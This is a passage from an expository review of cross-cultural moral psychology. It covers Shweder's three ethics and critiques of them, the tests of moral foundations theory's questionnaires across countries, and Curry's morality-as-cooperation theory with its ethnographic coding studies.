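That may well be true of the widow, but the reply explains less than it seems to. Suppose an American widow came to believe that her husband's ghost existed and would be jealous if she took a lover. Many Americans would tell her that he no longer had any claim on her. The spirit's displeasure counts as a wrong done to him only if a wife still owes her husband fidelity after his death. So the two groups could agree on all the facts about ghosts and fish and still disagree about whether a widow had wronged her husband. The harm in the Hindu account is real to those who believe in it, but it depends on a duty that belongs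 to the ethic of community.

Haidt describes similar evidence from Miller and two colleagues, who asked Americans and Indians about helping friends and strangers in various situations. The Americans regarded helping as a personal choice, while almost all the Indians regarded it as an obligation. Both groups knew that somebody needed help, so different factual beliefs are unlikely to explain the result. Even if both were thinking about welfare and differed only in how much of it we owe to one another, as Turiel could say, they drew the boundary between the moral and the personal in different places, and that boundary was supposed to be the same everywhere.

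It is even harder for Turiel to explain the poorer adults in Brazil who condemned the acts in Haidt's stories while denying that anyone was hurt. Turiel's reply therefore works best as a warning about particular cases. Before concluding that two societies have different moral categories, researchers should check that people in both are judging the same act, and many comparisons fail that check. But Turiel's reply doesn't show that all the differences would disappear if people agreed on the facts.

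### Whose ethic it is

Cecilia Wainryb, a developmental psychologist of Turiel's school, objects to the idea that cultures specialize in particular ethics. In *Moral Development in Culture*, Wainryb (2005) argues that cultural psychologists mistake the views of the people in charge for everyone's views. Her evidence comes largely from the Druze of northern Israel, a traditional community in which men have authority over their wives and daughters.

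Wainryb and Turiel asked Druze men and women about family disputes. Participants said that a wife should give way when her husband objected to something she wanted to do, and they spoke of duties and roles. When a wife objected to something her husband wanted to do, the same participants said that she should not interfere, and spoke of his freedom to choose. Women and girls also said that a man might divorce a wife who refused to give way, and might injure a wife or daughter who refused or throw her out of the house. They saw the restrictions on them as unfair.

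A widow interviewed in Bhubaneswar may avoid fish because she believes in the rule or because she fears her in-laws, and she could give the same answer in either case when asked whether the rule is right. Wainryb also cites studies in which Druze and Chinese children and adolescents defended freedom of speech and religion as rights that hold regardless of what the law allows, so they do not lack an ethic of autonomy.

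Her findings count more against the claim that whole societies can be sorted by their favorite ethic than against the ethics themselves. The Druze participants appealed to community or autonomy depending on who was complaining, as one would expect if both kinds of reason were available to everyone. Shweder can accept this because he never thought that Hindus had only one ethic, but he needs to explain why the powerful can so often choose which ethic applies in a dispute.

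### Jensen's manual and the ages of moral reasoning

Lene Arnett Jensen, a developmental psychologist who worked with Shweder, developed a method for classifying moral reasons by the three ethics. An interviewer asks whether something is right or wrong, then keeps asking why until the person runs out of reasons. Coders use Jensen's manual to assign each reason to one of the ethics and to one of 44 narrower types (15 for autonomy, 13 for community and 16 for divinity). For example, "rights" is a type of autonomy reason, and "God's authority" is a type of divinity reason.

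Jensen used this method in *Moral divisions within countries between orthodoxy and progressivism* to compare 80 adults aged 35 to 55 in India and the United States. In both countries, the religiously orthodox used the ethic of divinity more, and progressives used autonomy more. Within each group, Indians and Americans differed little. Jensen found the same division among young, middle-aged and older adults in a sample of 120 American Baptists. A conservative Hindu's arguments about assisted suicide may thus resemble a conservative Baptist's more than a liberal neighbor's. The result is less surprising given that Jensen chose the groups for their attitudes to religious authority, since people who accept that authority can be expected to mention it.

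She has also proposed a "template" for when each ethic appears in life. Reasons of autonomy appear early, since small children everywhere talk about being hurt and getting what they want, and they stay about equally common with age. Reasons of community become more common as children's social world expands beyond the family to friends, school and society. Reasons of divinity are rare in childhood and increase in adolescence, at least where people think of God as abstract and remote. Where children bathe, dress and feed the gods at home, as in some Hindu families, divinity should appear much sooner. How common each ethic is, and how that changes with age, varies by culture.

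Jensen and McKenzie, in *The Moral Reasoning of U.S. Evangelical and Mainline Protestant Children* (2016), tested the template on 120 American Presbyterians, half from an evangelical church and half from a more liberal "mainline" one. They asked each participant about five public issues, including divorce and capital punishment, and about one moral experience from the participant's own life. The table gives the average number of reasons of each kind that participants offered per public issue.

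| Church and age | Autonomy | Community | Divinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evangelical, 7–12 | 1.20 | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| Evangelical, 13–18 | 1.02 | 1.08 | 0.96 |
| Evangelical, 36–57 | 0.68 | 1.50 | 1.19 |
| Mainline, 7–12 | 1.49 | 0.57 | 0.07 |
| Mainline, 13–18 | 1.49 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| Mainline, 36–57 | 1.21 | 0.88 | 0.20 |

Community became more common between childhood and adolescence, as Jensen had predicted, and divinity rose steeply among evangelicals. She had also predicted that autonomy would decline with age among evangelicals and hold steady in the mainline church, but it declined in both. The researchers interviewed each person only once, so some of these differences may reflect when people grew up rather than how old they were.

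Mainline adults gave nearly twice as many reasons of divinity about their own conduct as about public issues (0.38 against 0.20), while evangelical adults gave fewer (0.78 against 1.19). Many liberal Protestants may think that God has something to say about their own lives but that it would be wrong to impose this on others. A survey that asked only about public controversies would make it look as if they hardly had an ethic of divinity.

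The evidence from India partly fits the template. *Moral Development in a Global World*, a volume edited by Jensen, includes interviews with 144 children in the city of Vadodara, aged about 8 and 11. Across five stories, they gave an average of 3.5 autonomy reasons, 3.0 divinity reasons and 1.2 community reasons. Divinity appeared early, with even the younger children explaining that a bad deed might cause someone to be reborn as an animal. But the older children used it no more than the younger ones, contrary to what the researchers had expected. The stories also encouraged divinity reasons, since one was about a broken idol and another about a girl who tastes the sweets meant for a god.

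None of this work could have found a fourth ethic. Jensen's coders agreed well about which ethic each reason belonged to, but their manual gave them only three to choose from. Questionnaires are a somewhat more independent test, because the answers could have grouped differently. Jensen and McKenzie cite surveys of a representative sample of American adults, and of less representative samples in Brazil, Israel, Japan, New Zealand, Britain and the United States, in which the answers did fall into three groups matching the ethics. This supports the scheme, but researchers wrote the questions with the three ethics in mind, so the surveys could not have revealed a kind of reason that the questions left out.

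## Moral foundations theory and the tests of its categories across cultures

Moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed in 2004, is the best-known attempt to list the basic categories of human morality. It holds that people everywhere are born with the beginnings of the same few moral concerns, and that each culture builds its own morality on them. Shweder found his categories in the reasons people gave. Haidt and his colleagues also claim to explain where their categories come from, and they wrote a questionnaire to measure them. Psychologists have since used it in dozens of countries, which has produced a good deal of evidence on whether people outside the West divide up morality as the theory predicts.

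### A first draft that cultures edit

Haidt and his colleagues call the foundations innate, by which they mean "organized in advance of experience". The phrase comes from the psychologist Gary Marcus, who compared what genes provide to the first draft of a book that experience then revises. On this view, children are not born with specific moral opinions, but they learn some moral lessons more easily than others. According to Wild, Fobi and Möhring (2025), in *Inspecting the factors of individualizing and binding moral value orientation*, the theory also assumes that moral judgments begin as quick intuitions, with reasoning mostly coming afterwards, and that morality rests on several values rather than a single one such as justice.

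Haidt and his colleagues think each foundation evolved because it helped our ancestors deal with a recurring problem. It originally responded to signs of that problem, but other things can now trigger it, and cultures have based virtues on it.

| Foundation | Original problem | Things that set it off today | Virtues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Keeping helpless children alive | A stranger's crying, a picture of a baby seal | Kindness |
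| Fairness | Exchanging favors without losing out to cheats | Infidelity, a vending machine that keeps the money | Justice, trustworthiness |
| Loyalty | Holding a coalition together against rivals | Nations, sports teams | Patriotism, self-sacrifice |
| Authority | Getting along in a hierarchy | Bosses, respected professionals | Obedience, deference |
| Purity | Avoiding disease | Unfamiliar sexual practices, desecration | Chastity, cleanliness |

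According to the theory, a Brahmin appalled by an eldest son who cuts his hair just after his father's death and an American appalled by the man with the supermarket chicken share a foundation, purity, which their cultures have attached to different acts. Its proponents call care and fairness *individualizing* foundations, because they protect individuals, and the other three *binding* foundations, because they hold groups together. In American studies, liberals score slightly higher than conservatives on the individualizing foundations, and conservatives score higher on the binding ones.

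In 2013 Jesse Graham, Haidt and others set out five conditions that a concern must meet to count as a foundation. People must commonly judge others by it, even when they are not involved. It must provoke quick, automatic feelings. It must be widespread across cultures, though it need not be universal. There must be evidence that humans are innately prepared for it, such as signs of it in infants or other primates. And evolutionary theorists must already have a good explanation of how it arose. Because a foundation need not be universal, finding a single society without a concern for purity, for example, would not refute the theory. The conditions also don't settle how many foundations there are, because a concern that meets all five might contain two narrower ones that also meet them.

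### How a questionnaire can test a carving

The original Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which Graham and others published in 2011, has thirty questions, six for each foundation. In half of them, respondents rate how relevant something is to their judgments of right and wrong, such as whether some people were treated differently from others. In the rest, they rate how much they agree with a statement, such as that people should not do disgusting things even if nobody gets hurt.

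Suppose a thousand people answer all thirty questions, and those who agree more strongly that compassion is a great virtue also tend to agree more strongly that everyone should comfort those in trouble. If these answers do little to predict their views on obedience, it is reasonable to suppose that one concern lies behind their answers on compassion and a different one behind their answers on obedience. Factor analysis applies this reasoning statistically. Researchers use it to work out how few hidden variables, called factors, would account for the correlations among all the answers. Each question has a *loading* on each factor, usually between 0 and 1, which measures how closely the answers follow that factor. If the theory is right, the thirty questions should fall into five groups, and each question should load heavily on its own group's factor and hardly at all on the others.

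Factor analysis only works where people disagree. If everybody in a village thinks neglecting one's parents is equally terrible, their answers on the subject won't vary, and a researcher will find no factor for filial duty, however much it matters there. A factor is a way in which people differ, which is not quite the same as a category they use when they make moral judgments.

### When two countries' scores are comparable

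Before comparing countries, researchers need to check that the questions work the same way in each, which they can do at three levels of strictness. *Configural* invariance means the same questions group together in every country. *Metric* invariance means the loadings also match, so a given difference in concern produces the same difference in answers everywhere. *Scalar* invariance means the intercepts match as well, so people in different countries who are equally concerned give the same answer.

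Imagine a survey that asks people in two countries how far they agree, from 1 to 5, that the body is a temple. Each person's concern for purity, which nobody can observe directly, runs from 0 to 10. The standard model of their answers is a straight line:

answer = baseline + loading × concern

| | Baseline | Loading | Average concern | Average answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 1.0 | 0.4 | 5 | 3.0 |
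| Country B | 2.0 | 0.4 | 4 | 3.6 |

People in B score higher although they care less about purity. Perhaps the sentence comes from a scripture that they all learned at school, and few of them like to disagree with it. Because the loadings match, researchers could still compare how concern for purity changes with age in the two countries, but they couldn't say which country cares more. If the loading in B were only 0.1, they couldn't make the age comparison either, since even a large difference in concern would hardly affect the answers.

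Researchers can find a mismatched baseline only by comparing one question with another. If people in B score lower than people in A on five purity questions but higher on the temple question, the temple question probably has the mismatched baseline. But if people in B tend to agree with whatever a survey asks, the baselines of all six questions will be higher, no question will stand out, and researchers will conclude that people in B care more about purity.

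### Twenty-seven countries and thirty

*Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) cites two large tests of the original questionnaire that seem to contradict each other. Kathryn Iurino and Gerard Saucier used the short, 20-question version with students in 27 countries and could not get the five-factor model to work. Doğruyol, Alper and Yılmaz used the same version with data from 30 societies and concluded, in *The Five-Factor Model of the Moral Foundations Theory Is Stable* (2019), that the five factors were stable.

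Iurino and Saucier analyzed their countries in three sets of nine, each drawn from nearly every region of the world. In every country of the first set, the estimated correlation between at least two foundations was above 1, which is impossible and usually means that a model has more factors than the answers can support. When they pooled those countries' answers, only 10 of the 20 questions went mainly with the foundation they were meant to measure. They then built a looser model in which some questions counted toward several foundations. This model ran in six countries of the second set and only two of the third.

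They then tested the three levels of invariance in those six countries. The comparative fit index, a common measure of how well a model fits the data, has a maximum of 1, and researchers usually want at least 0.90 and preferably 0.95. The index was 0.87 when only the grouping of questions had to match across countries, 0.82 when the loadings also had to match, and 0.62 when the baselines had to match as well.

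Some of this may be due to the survey, which was short and had its questions in a fixed order. But the same students' answers to questionnaires about personality and general beliefs held up better across countries. An international team designed the beliefs questionnaire from the start, whereas Western researchers wrote the moral one and others then translated it.

Doğruyol and his colleagues reached a more favorable verdict largely because they set an easier test. Atari and colleagues point out that Doğruyol's team sorted societies into two groups, WEIRD and non-WEIRD, instead of treating each separately. Pooling gives large samples, which make the calculations less likely to break down, but it also hides differences within each group. If loyalty merges with authority in one country and with purity in another, the pooled answers may still show three factors. The word "stable" also applies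 only to the grouping of questions. Doğruyol and colleagues found that the loadings differed between the two groups, which by the usual standard rules out comparing average scores. So the two teams disagree about whether the five categories exist everywhere, but neither result would justify ranking countries by how much they care about purity.

The five-factor model has also had problems in Western samples. Atari and colleagues cite a British study that did not find the five factors and proposed two, compassion and traditionalism. Iurino and Saucier cite another in which Black and White students in the United States had the same loadings but different baselines. *Moral Foundations Questionnaire and Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale* describes 1,496 students who answered two instruments in Dutch. Five foundations were too many for the short questionnaire, on which purity and fairness were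 very highly correlated. The five held up on the other instrument, which asks how much money people would want for breaking each kind of rule. Culture cannot explain this difference because the same students answered both.

### Two kinds of fairness

Atari, Haidt and Graham, with three others, responded by writing a new questionnaire and changing the theory. Some critics had complained that the old version neglected equality, and others that it neglected merit. If two people earn a bonus together and one did most of the work, someone who values equality will want to split it evenly, and someone who values proportionality will want to give more to the harder worker. Both would call their solution fair. The theory now has six foundations, with equality and proportionality in place of fairness.

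Atari and colleagues tested the new questionnaire in three studies with about 8,700 people from 25 populations. The main study covered 19 countries, from Argentina to the United Arab Emirates, with just over 200 people in each, chosen to match the country by age, sex and politics. The average correlation between people's scores on equality and proportionality was only 0.21, though the scores should rise and fall together if the two were one concern. The correlation ranged from 0.47 in the Emirates to -0.04 in Belgium, where the scores were essentially unrelated. The researchers suggest that the two concerns separate more clearly in WEIRD societies. They may be right, but their estimate of the trend is not much larger than its margin of error.

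Atari and colleagues reported that, in a later, mostly American sample, scores on the old fairness scale were more closely associated with equality (0.33) than with proportionality (0.20). This casts some doubt on the earlier finding that liberals care more than conservatives about fairness. Across the 19 countries, people on the left scored higher on equality and people on the right scored higher on proportionality, so the earlier finding may partly reflect which kind of fairness the old scale mainly measured.

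There is good evidence, then, that fairness is not a single concern, but the case for exactly six foundations is weaker. The team had settled on six before collecting any data. They cut 116 statements to 36, partly by discarding those that loaded on more than one factor, so a statement that most people connect with both loyalty and authority was unlikely to survive. At an intermediate stage, they checked how many factors the answers supported and found between five and seven, depending on the settings. In the main study, the strict six-factor model reached 0.90 on the comparative fit index in only two of the 19 countries, although most other measures of fit were acceptable.

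Many of the surviving statements also nearly paraphrase one another. One says that caring for people who have suffered is an important virtue, and another that compassion for those who are suffering is one of the most crucial virtues. Three of the six equality statements say that things would be better if everyone had about the same income. People who agree with one such statement will naturally agree with the next, which produces a clean factor whether or not the statements cover a basic moral category.

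All six equality statements concern the sharing of money or other resources. The team drafted one about equal opportunities but dropped it, so a person who wants equal chances but does not mind unequal incomes will score low on equality. They also drafted several statements about need, such as that national resources should go to different areas according to their need, but put these under proportionality and dropped them after the first round. The psychologist Morton Deutsch, whom they cite, listed need as a principle of justice alongside equality and proportionality in 1975. With a few more statements about need, fairness might have split into equality, proportionality and need.

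### Country and kin

In the second round, 971 people in the United States, India and Iran rated 90 statements, and the team ran a factor analysis on 73 of them. One statement that the team eventually discarded, that people should remain loyal to their families, loaded 0.20 on the factor for loyalty to one's country. It loaded 0.42 on another factor, together with learning from one's elders, obeying one's parents, honoring one's ancestors and cherishing traditional values.

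The researchers call this second factor authority, but the statement that employees should do what their bosses tell them loaded only 0.23 on it. The factor looks at least as much like filial duty as like respect for rank, and someone who thinks in terms of *buxiao* would probably find it familiar. The evidence is limited, since the analysis pooled three countries, and Indians agreed more than Americans with nearly all of these statements, which would make the statements correlate. Still, a cross-cultural test should be able to detect this kind of grouping. The final questionnaire can't, because its loyalty statements mention country, community and sports teams but not family, while obedience to parents appears under authority, next to the value of a strong leader.

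Wild and colleagues cite a study of British and American participants in which loyalty to a group and loyalty to a nation formed separate factors. In *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany*, Musa, Müller and Hopp (2026) plan to test a seven-factor model with the same division on about 1,200 Germans. They also mention liberty, honor and ownership as other foundations researchers have considered.

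### Why Egypt scores high and Japan low

The new questionnaire was meant to make countries comparable, and it clearly does this better than the old one. Atari and his colleagues estimated each country's average with a method called alignment, which searches for a solution in which most baselines nearly match and a few differ a lot. By convention, researchers accept the result if no more than a quarter of the baselines differ a lot. The table gives that share for each foundation, along with the lowest and highest country averages on the five-point scale.

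| Foundation | Baselines out of line | Lowest average | Highest average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 5.3% | Japan, 3.03 | Egypt, 4.38 |
| Equality | 21.9% | Japan, 2.27 | Egypt, 3.56 |
| Proportionality | 11.4% | Japan, 3.14 | Egypt, 4.37 |
| Loyalty | 24.6% | Japan, 2.66 | Egypt, 4.42 |
| Authority | 16.7% | Japan, 2.67 | Nigeria, 4.21 |
| Purity | 39.5% | Ireland, 2.51 | Egypt, 4.19 |

Egyptians may care more than Japanese people about suffering, income equality, merit, patriotism and tradition, or they may agree more readily with survey statements. Agreement raises the score on all 36 statements, so the scores cannot distinguish moral concern from a habit of agreeing. Alignment would not reveal this habit, because the habit would shift every baseline together.

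Atari and colleagues also found that countries culturally more distant from the United States tended to score higher on every foundation, though for equality the link could be due to chance. A habit of agreeing with questionnaire statements could also produce this pattern, but it would not easily explain why the link was much stronger for purity (0.43) than for the others (0.15 to 0.25). However, purity is the only foundation that failed the test for comparing averages across countries, so its result is the least reliable, and the researchers advise caution about it.

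### How the foundations hang together

Cultures may differ in how the foundations relate to one another as well as in their average scores. Haidt's original account of American politics depended on a pattern in which care and fairness form one cluster and loyalty, authority and purity form another. Hundreds of thousands of Americans who took the old questionnaire online showed this pattern clearly, but in Iran, Atari and two colleagues found the foundations much more closely interconnected.

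With the new questionnaire, 16 of the 19 countries showed a single cluster containing all six foundations. In Ireland and New Zealand, care and equality formed one cluster and the other foundations a second, much as in the United States. Peru also had two clusters, but equality was grouped with purity. Authority had the strongest links to the other foundations in 14 countries, as did loyalty in Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Argentina, equality in Belgium, and proportionality in Morocco. With about 200 people per country, some of these differences are probably noise. But the division into individualizing and binding foundations seems to be mainly a feature of the United States and a few countries like it.

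Care had stronger links to the other foundations in countries culturally farther from the United States, such as Nigeria and Kenya. Across the 14 countries for which the team had a measure of cultural distance, the correlation between that distance and the strength of Care's links was 0.76. This fits poorly with the idea that concern about harm is particular to the secular West, though a foundation can be strongly linked to the others without being the one people value most.

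Later studies in single countries mostly agree with these findings. Wild and colleagues analyzed the answers of 1,049 trainee teachers in Ghana and found the six foundations, but only weak support for the individualizing and binding groups. They cite similar support for the six from Türkiye, where researchers tested 1,099 people who roughly matched the population in age and sex. The six-factor model fitted the Turkish answers very well once the researchers let each statement count toward several foundations, but five statements were still more strongly associated with a foundation other than their own. The individualizing and binding groups were so highly correlated, at 0.87 or above, that the researchers replaced them with one overall score. Turkish participants divided mainly into high and low scorers across all the foundations. This could reflect a general difference in moral seriousness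 or, again, a habit of agreeing with statements.

Wild and colleagues also look for the foundations in the traditional ethics of the Akan, Ghana's largest ethnic group, and find parallels to most of them, including respect for elders and chiefs, solidarity within the community and a strong belief in supernatural forces. But when they describe Akan ethics in its own terms, they identify two central values, community and life. Duties to the community extend to ancestors, and the Akan condemn suicide and abortion because they destroy life. An Akan teacher could agree with all six sets of statements in the questionnaire and still sort conduct into two categories, which no analysis of the answers would show.

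### Pictures for the Hadza and the Datoga

Nearly everyone in these studies could read, and most answered online. In *Unearthing the Foundations*, Misiak, Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues (2024) tested the original five foundations among three peoples of Tanzania: the Hadza, who hunt and gather; the Datoga, who herd livestock; and the Iraqw, who farm and herd. Because many of them read little or not at all, the researchers made the Moral Foundations Boards, a set of pictures showing violations of each foundation. They compared the responses with those of an American sample.

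A later preprint of *Unearthing the Foundations* reports that the five-factor structure did not consistently appear. The Hadza and the Datoga were more sensitive than the Americans to violations of purity and less sensitive to violations of care.

The Hadza result is among the most important evidence against a universal list of foundations, because the theory holds that people inherited the foundations from hunter-gatherer ancestors. But a new test can also fail because of its own flaws. Each picture has to show a particular act, and an act that is a typical breach of loyalty in Chicago may not concern anyone in a Hadza camp. A defender of the theory could say that the researchers drew acts that don't trigger the foundations among the Hadza.

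If the purity pictures don't form a single category for the Hadza, a high average on them shows only that the Hadza reacted strongly to those pictures, not how much they care about purity. Their lower sensitivity to care is also the opposite of the result from the 19 countries, where people farther from the United States endorsed care slightly more. But none of those samples resembled the Hadza, and agreeing that compassion is a virtue is quite different from reacting to a drawing of someone in pain.

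### How long the list should be

Several distinct moral concerns recur in most places psychologists have studied. People who care a great deal about suffering are not always the ones who care most about merit, equal incomes, their country or chastity. This counts against the view that all moral opinions vary along a single line, but it leaves open whether the purity statements are ultimately about harm, as Gray and his colleagues argue. The number of concerns and the way they are related have not proved stable.

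A defender of the theory can reply that questionnaires measure morality after culture has shaped it, not the innate foundations themselves. Cultures might start with the same foundations, but some might merge loyalty with authority while others keep them apart. This may well be true, but if so, the questionnaires can't support the theory either. Answers from adults in 19 countries that fit six factors are no more evidence for six innate foundations than the Hadza results are evidence against five. Evidence about the innate foundations would have to come from infants, other primates or the evolutionary models themselves.

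The splitting of fairness is a problem for those sources too. Haidt and his colleagues judged that fairness met all five of their conditions, including innateness and an evolutionary explanation, and a decade later they divided it in two. They may have been right both times, but in that case meeting the conditions does not show that a foundation is a single thing, and any other foundation on the list could also be split.

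On the new questionnaire, the purity factor mostly concerns sexual morality. The statements about chastity and virginity load 0.84 and 0.79 on it. The statement that the body is a temple loads only 0.21 on purity and 0.37 on authority, and the preference for natural medicines loads 0.25 on purity. Bodily sanctity and naturalness may be separate concerns, but the questionnaire has too few statements about them to identify them as separate factors.

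Atari and colleagues note that the theory's founders always cared more about pluralism, the claim that morality is more than one thing, than about any fixed number of foundations. That makes revisions like this one easy to accept. But pluralism does not determine where the boundaries between foundations fall, and the number of foundations researchers find depends partly on how finely they divide their questions. Someone who wrote six similar statements about duties to the dead would probably find a separate factor for them, at least in countries where people disagree about those duties.

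## The case that morality everywhere is a set of rules for cooperation

Moral foundations theory lists the basic moral concerns but has no rule for deciding how many there should be. Oliver Scott Curry, then a researcher at the University of Oxford, thinks his theory, morality as cooperation, provides one. It holds that moral rules are solutions to problems that people keep running into when they live together, so anyone who knew the problems could predict the rules. *Morality as cooperation* (2016), which sets out the theory, gives some everyday examples: someone's country comes under attack just as their mother falls seriously ill, someone borrows £10 from a wealthy friend who forgets about it, and two friends spot a £20 note on the ground. On Curry's account, these raise different moral questions because they are different problems of cooperation.

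### From a fruit tree to a moral rule

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. In a non-zero-sum game, one player's gain doesn't have to be another's loss, and both can come out ahead if they act in the right combination. *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) identifies seven kinds of cooperation in non-zero-sum games and argues that each gives rise to a moral value.

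This example uses invented numbers to illustrate respect for property. Suppose you and someone else want the same fruit tree, which holds enough for four meals, and each of you can fight or yield. If you both fight, each has an even chance of winning the four meals or suffering an injury as bad as losing ten, an average loss of three meals. If you both yield, you share the fruit. The table gives the payoffs in meals, yours first.

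| | The other person fights | The other person yields |
|---|---|---|
| **You fight** | −3, −3 | 4, 0 |
| **You yield** | 0, 4 | 2, 2 |

You do best by doing the opposite of what the other person does, but you don't know what that will be. In the stable mixture of fighting and yielding, each person fights 40% of the time and gets 1.2 meals on average. Now suppose everyone expects whoever reached the tree first to defend it and the latecomer to yield. Nobody fights, and people who come first as often as they come second average two meals. Nobody gains by breaking the rule alone, either. A latecomer who fights can expect to lose three meals instead of merely going without, and a holder who yields gets two meals instead of four. By praising respect for possession and despising thieves, a society helps to keep this rule in place. (The same numbers would support the opposite rule, by which holders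 always give way, so the game explains why people need some rule about possession better than it explains which one they have.)

The other arguments are similar. Genes that lead animals to help relatives can spread because relatives often carry copies of them, so people value family. People who have to act together do better if they are loyal to their group and follow its conventions. People who trade favors need protection against those who take favors without returning them, so they reward reciprocity and punish cheating. Rivals over food or territory can display their strength and let the weaker side back down, which is why, according to the theory, people admire both bravery and deference. Rivals can also divide what they are fighting over, which the theory treats as the origin of fairness.

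Curry and his colleagues see this derivation as their main advantage over moral foundations theory, whose list they call ad hoc. But the mathematics doesn't fully determine how to divide up the values. Bravery, respect, fairness and property all come from one problem, conflict over resources, so counting problems instead of solutions would give four values rather than seven. Reciprocity includes gratitude, revenge and forgiveness, which many people would regard as quite different. Game theory can explain why a society would praise all of these, but that doesn't show that the society groups them as the theory does.

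### Sixty societies and an admired theft

If the theory is right, people everywhere should approve of all seven kinds of behavior. Curry and colleagues tested this with the Human Relations Area Files, a digital archive of ethnographies. They used a standard sample of 60 societies, chosen at random within each of six world regions. The archive holds at least 1,200 pages on each society, and at least one ethnographer had lived there for more than a year and knew the language.

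The researchers collected the paragraphs that the archive's indexers had labeled as about ethics or norms, and found others by keyword search. This gave them 3,460 paragraphs from 603 sources, the oldest from 1704. Curry and Mullins read them all and noted whether each one presented any of the seven behaviors as good or bad. A third coder, who did not know the hypothesis, then read the 1,426 paragraphs they thought relevant. The third coder's agreement with their codes was moderate, at 0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the three settled their differences by discussion. This left 962 observations of approval or disapproval, of which 961 were approving.

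| Value | Examples of what counted | Approving paragraphs | Share of societies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | Caring for a frail relative, avenging a relative's death | 214 | 78% |
| Group | Working in a team, adopting local conventions | 127 | 73% |
| Reciprocity | Returning a favor, taking revenge, forgiving people who apologize | 151 | 72% |
| Bravery | Courage in battle, withstanding pain | 101 | 53% |
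| Respect | Obeying superiors, showing respect to parents | 133 | 58% |
| Fairness | Dividing a disputed resource, compromising | 17 | 15% |
| Property | Not stealing, at least from one's own group | 218 | 90% |

The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia. According to one ethnographer, they admired a man who stole openly, because it showed that he was not afraid of anyone. Seven other paragraphs on the Chuuk describe respect for property as good. Curry and his colleagues think that in this case admiration for dominance outweighed respect for property.

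This is good evidence that societies do not regard these values as bad. If many societies thought it shameful to help relatives, a search like this would probably have found one. The result counts against John Locke's claim in 1690 that almost every moral principle was condemned by some whole society.

Still, some of the agreement comes from the method. The coders counted the mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval. Several of the behaviors also have names that already imply approval or disapproval. If a man charged the enemy alone and his neighbors thought him foolish, an ethnographer would be unlikely to record that they disapproved of bravery. "Theft" means taking what one has no right to take, so people can agree that theft is wrong but disagree about which takings are thefts. Curry and his colleagues noticed that societies varied considerably in who could own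 what, including whether people could own each other.

The researchers had trouble coding fairness. They counted only sharing that settled or prevented a dispute, whereas the independent coder counted any kind of sharing, and agreement on this value was barely better than chance (0.14). The ethnographies contained plenty of praise for sharing and generosity, and scorn for stinginess. But the researchers often couldn't tell whether the recipients were relatives, friends or members of the same group, so they could not assign the praise to any of the seven values. Leaving it out was reasonable in a study of whether people approve of the seven. But the difficulty of classifying it suggests that many of these societies have a single virtue, generosity, that the theory splits into several, though the ethnographies may just not have recorded who was sharing with whom.

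Curry put the conclusion more strongly in a 2019 World Economic Forum article, writing, "Everyone everywhere shares a common moral code." But on average, the researchers found 4.4 of the seven values in each society. Some values are probably missing only from the record, since societies with more paragraphs in the archive tended to show more of them. *Gods are watching and so what?*, a study of religious belief in 15 cultures, warns that databases coded from ethnographies tend to have systematic gaps, unrepresentative samples and dated coding schemes.

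The researchers also did not claim that every society ranks the values alike. They recorded only whether people approved of a behavior, but they had the impression that some societies put family before group while others did the reverse, and that some insisted on revenge while others put the peace of the group first. The theory predicts such differences, because people should care most about the kinds of cooperation that matter most where they live. For example, a herder with movable wealth and no police might benefit more from a reputation for revenge than a farmer living among relatives. The study did not test this prediction.

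### Counting moral words in 256 societies

In *Moral universals*, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) added the other 196 societies for which the archive has paragraphs labeled as ethics, using a dictionary instead of human readers. With help from five colleagues and a database of English synonyms, they listed words that go with keeping or breaking each of the seven rules. The family list includes "clan" and "cousinly", the fairness list includes "split the difference", and the list for property violations includes "carjack". A program then calculated the percentage of words in each of 9,653 paragraphs that came from each list.

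The percentages differed little between parts of the world. The largest difference was for heroism, which in this study included generosity as well as bravery. Words about heroism made up 0.91% of the text on European societies and 0.27% of the text on North American ones. Even for heroism, region accounted for only about 6% of the variation between paragraphs, and whether people lived by farming, herding or foraging accounted for about 2%.

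To check the dictionary, the researchers compared it with the earlier hand coding of 2,436 paragraphs. The two agreed about 80% of the time, but that figure makes the dictionary look more accurate than it was. The human coders had found family values in 138 of the paragraphs. The dictionary caught 110 of these but also flagged 469 paragraphs where the coders had found no family values. A program that never flagged family values would have agreed with the coders 94% of the time. Corrected for chance, agreement ranged from 0.08 for fairness to 0.25 for family. The dictionary found fairness in 58% of the original societies, compared with 15% for the human coders.

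Alfano and colleagues acknowledge that the method overestimates how common the values are, but argue that it probably does so equally in the new and old societies, so the true frequencies should be similar too. This is plausible, but nobody has hand-coded the new societies to check. They also acknowledge that the dictionary cannot distinguish approval from disapproval, since "helping your family is good" and "helping your family is bad" get the same score. The larger study therefore adds evidence that ethnographers everywhere write about kin, rank and property when they write about ethics. The evidence that people approve of the seven behaviors still comes almost entirely from the first 60 societies.

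The examples the researchers found by reading some of the flagged paragraphs are more informative, and several describe theft that people admired. Among Greek shepherds, even the victims of an animal thief admired him if he escaped capture. On the island of Wogeo, off New Guinea, relatives of young men who stole from another village's gardens thought it a good joke and a proof of virility. Pashtun parents encouraged children to steal from other houses and from each other, as a sign of self-reliance. Among the Bedouin, stealing an enemy's cattle was "not robbery but an exploit to be proud of".

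Alfano and his colleagues interpret these cases as conflicts between values, in which courage outweighs property. That fits the Greek shepherds well, since their ethnographer adds that the thief's bravery did not make the theft legitimate. It fits the Bedouin less well, because they did not class the raid as robbery at all, though an English reader would put it in the same category as ordinary theft.

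The !Kung of southern Africa come closest to lacking one of the seven values. The anthropologist Richard Lee reported that they did not value fighting and had no ideal of brave, aggressive manhood. Their heroes were healers, and proud men were misfits. A defender of the theory could reply that the !Kung settled conflicts in other ways and so had less need to admire fighters, or that they valued other kinds of courage.

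### What people list when nobody supplies the categories

In *The Cognitive and Cultural Foundations of Moral Behavior* (2018), Purzycki, Pisor and colleagues used people's own answers instead of a preset list. They asked more than 600 people at eight sites to name up to five behaviors that make someone a good person and up to five that make someone a bad one. They scored each answer by how many people gave it and how early they listed it. The table shows the top answer at each site, leaving out those that only repeated the question, such as having a good heart.

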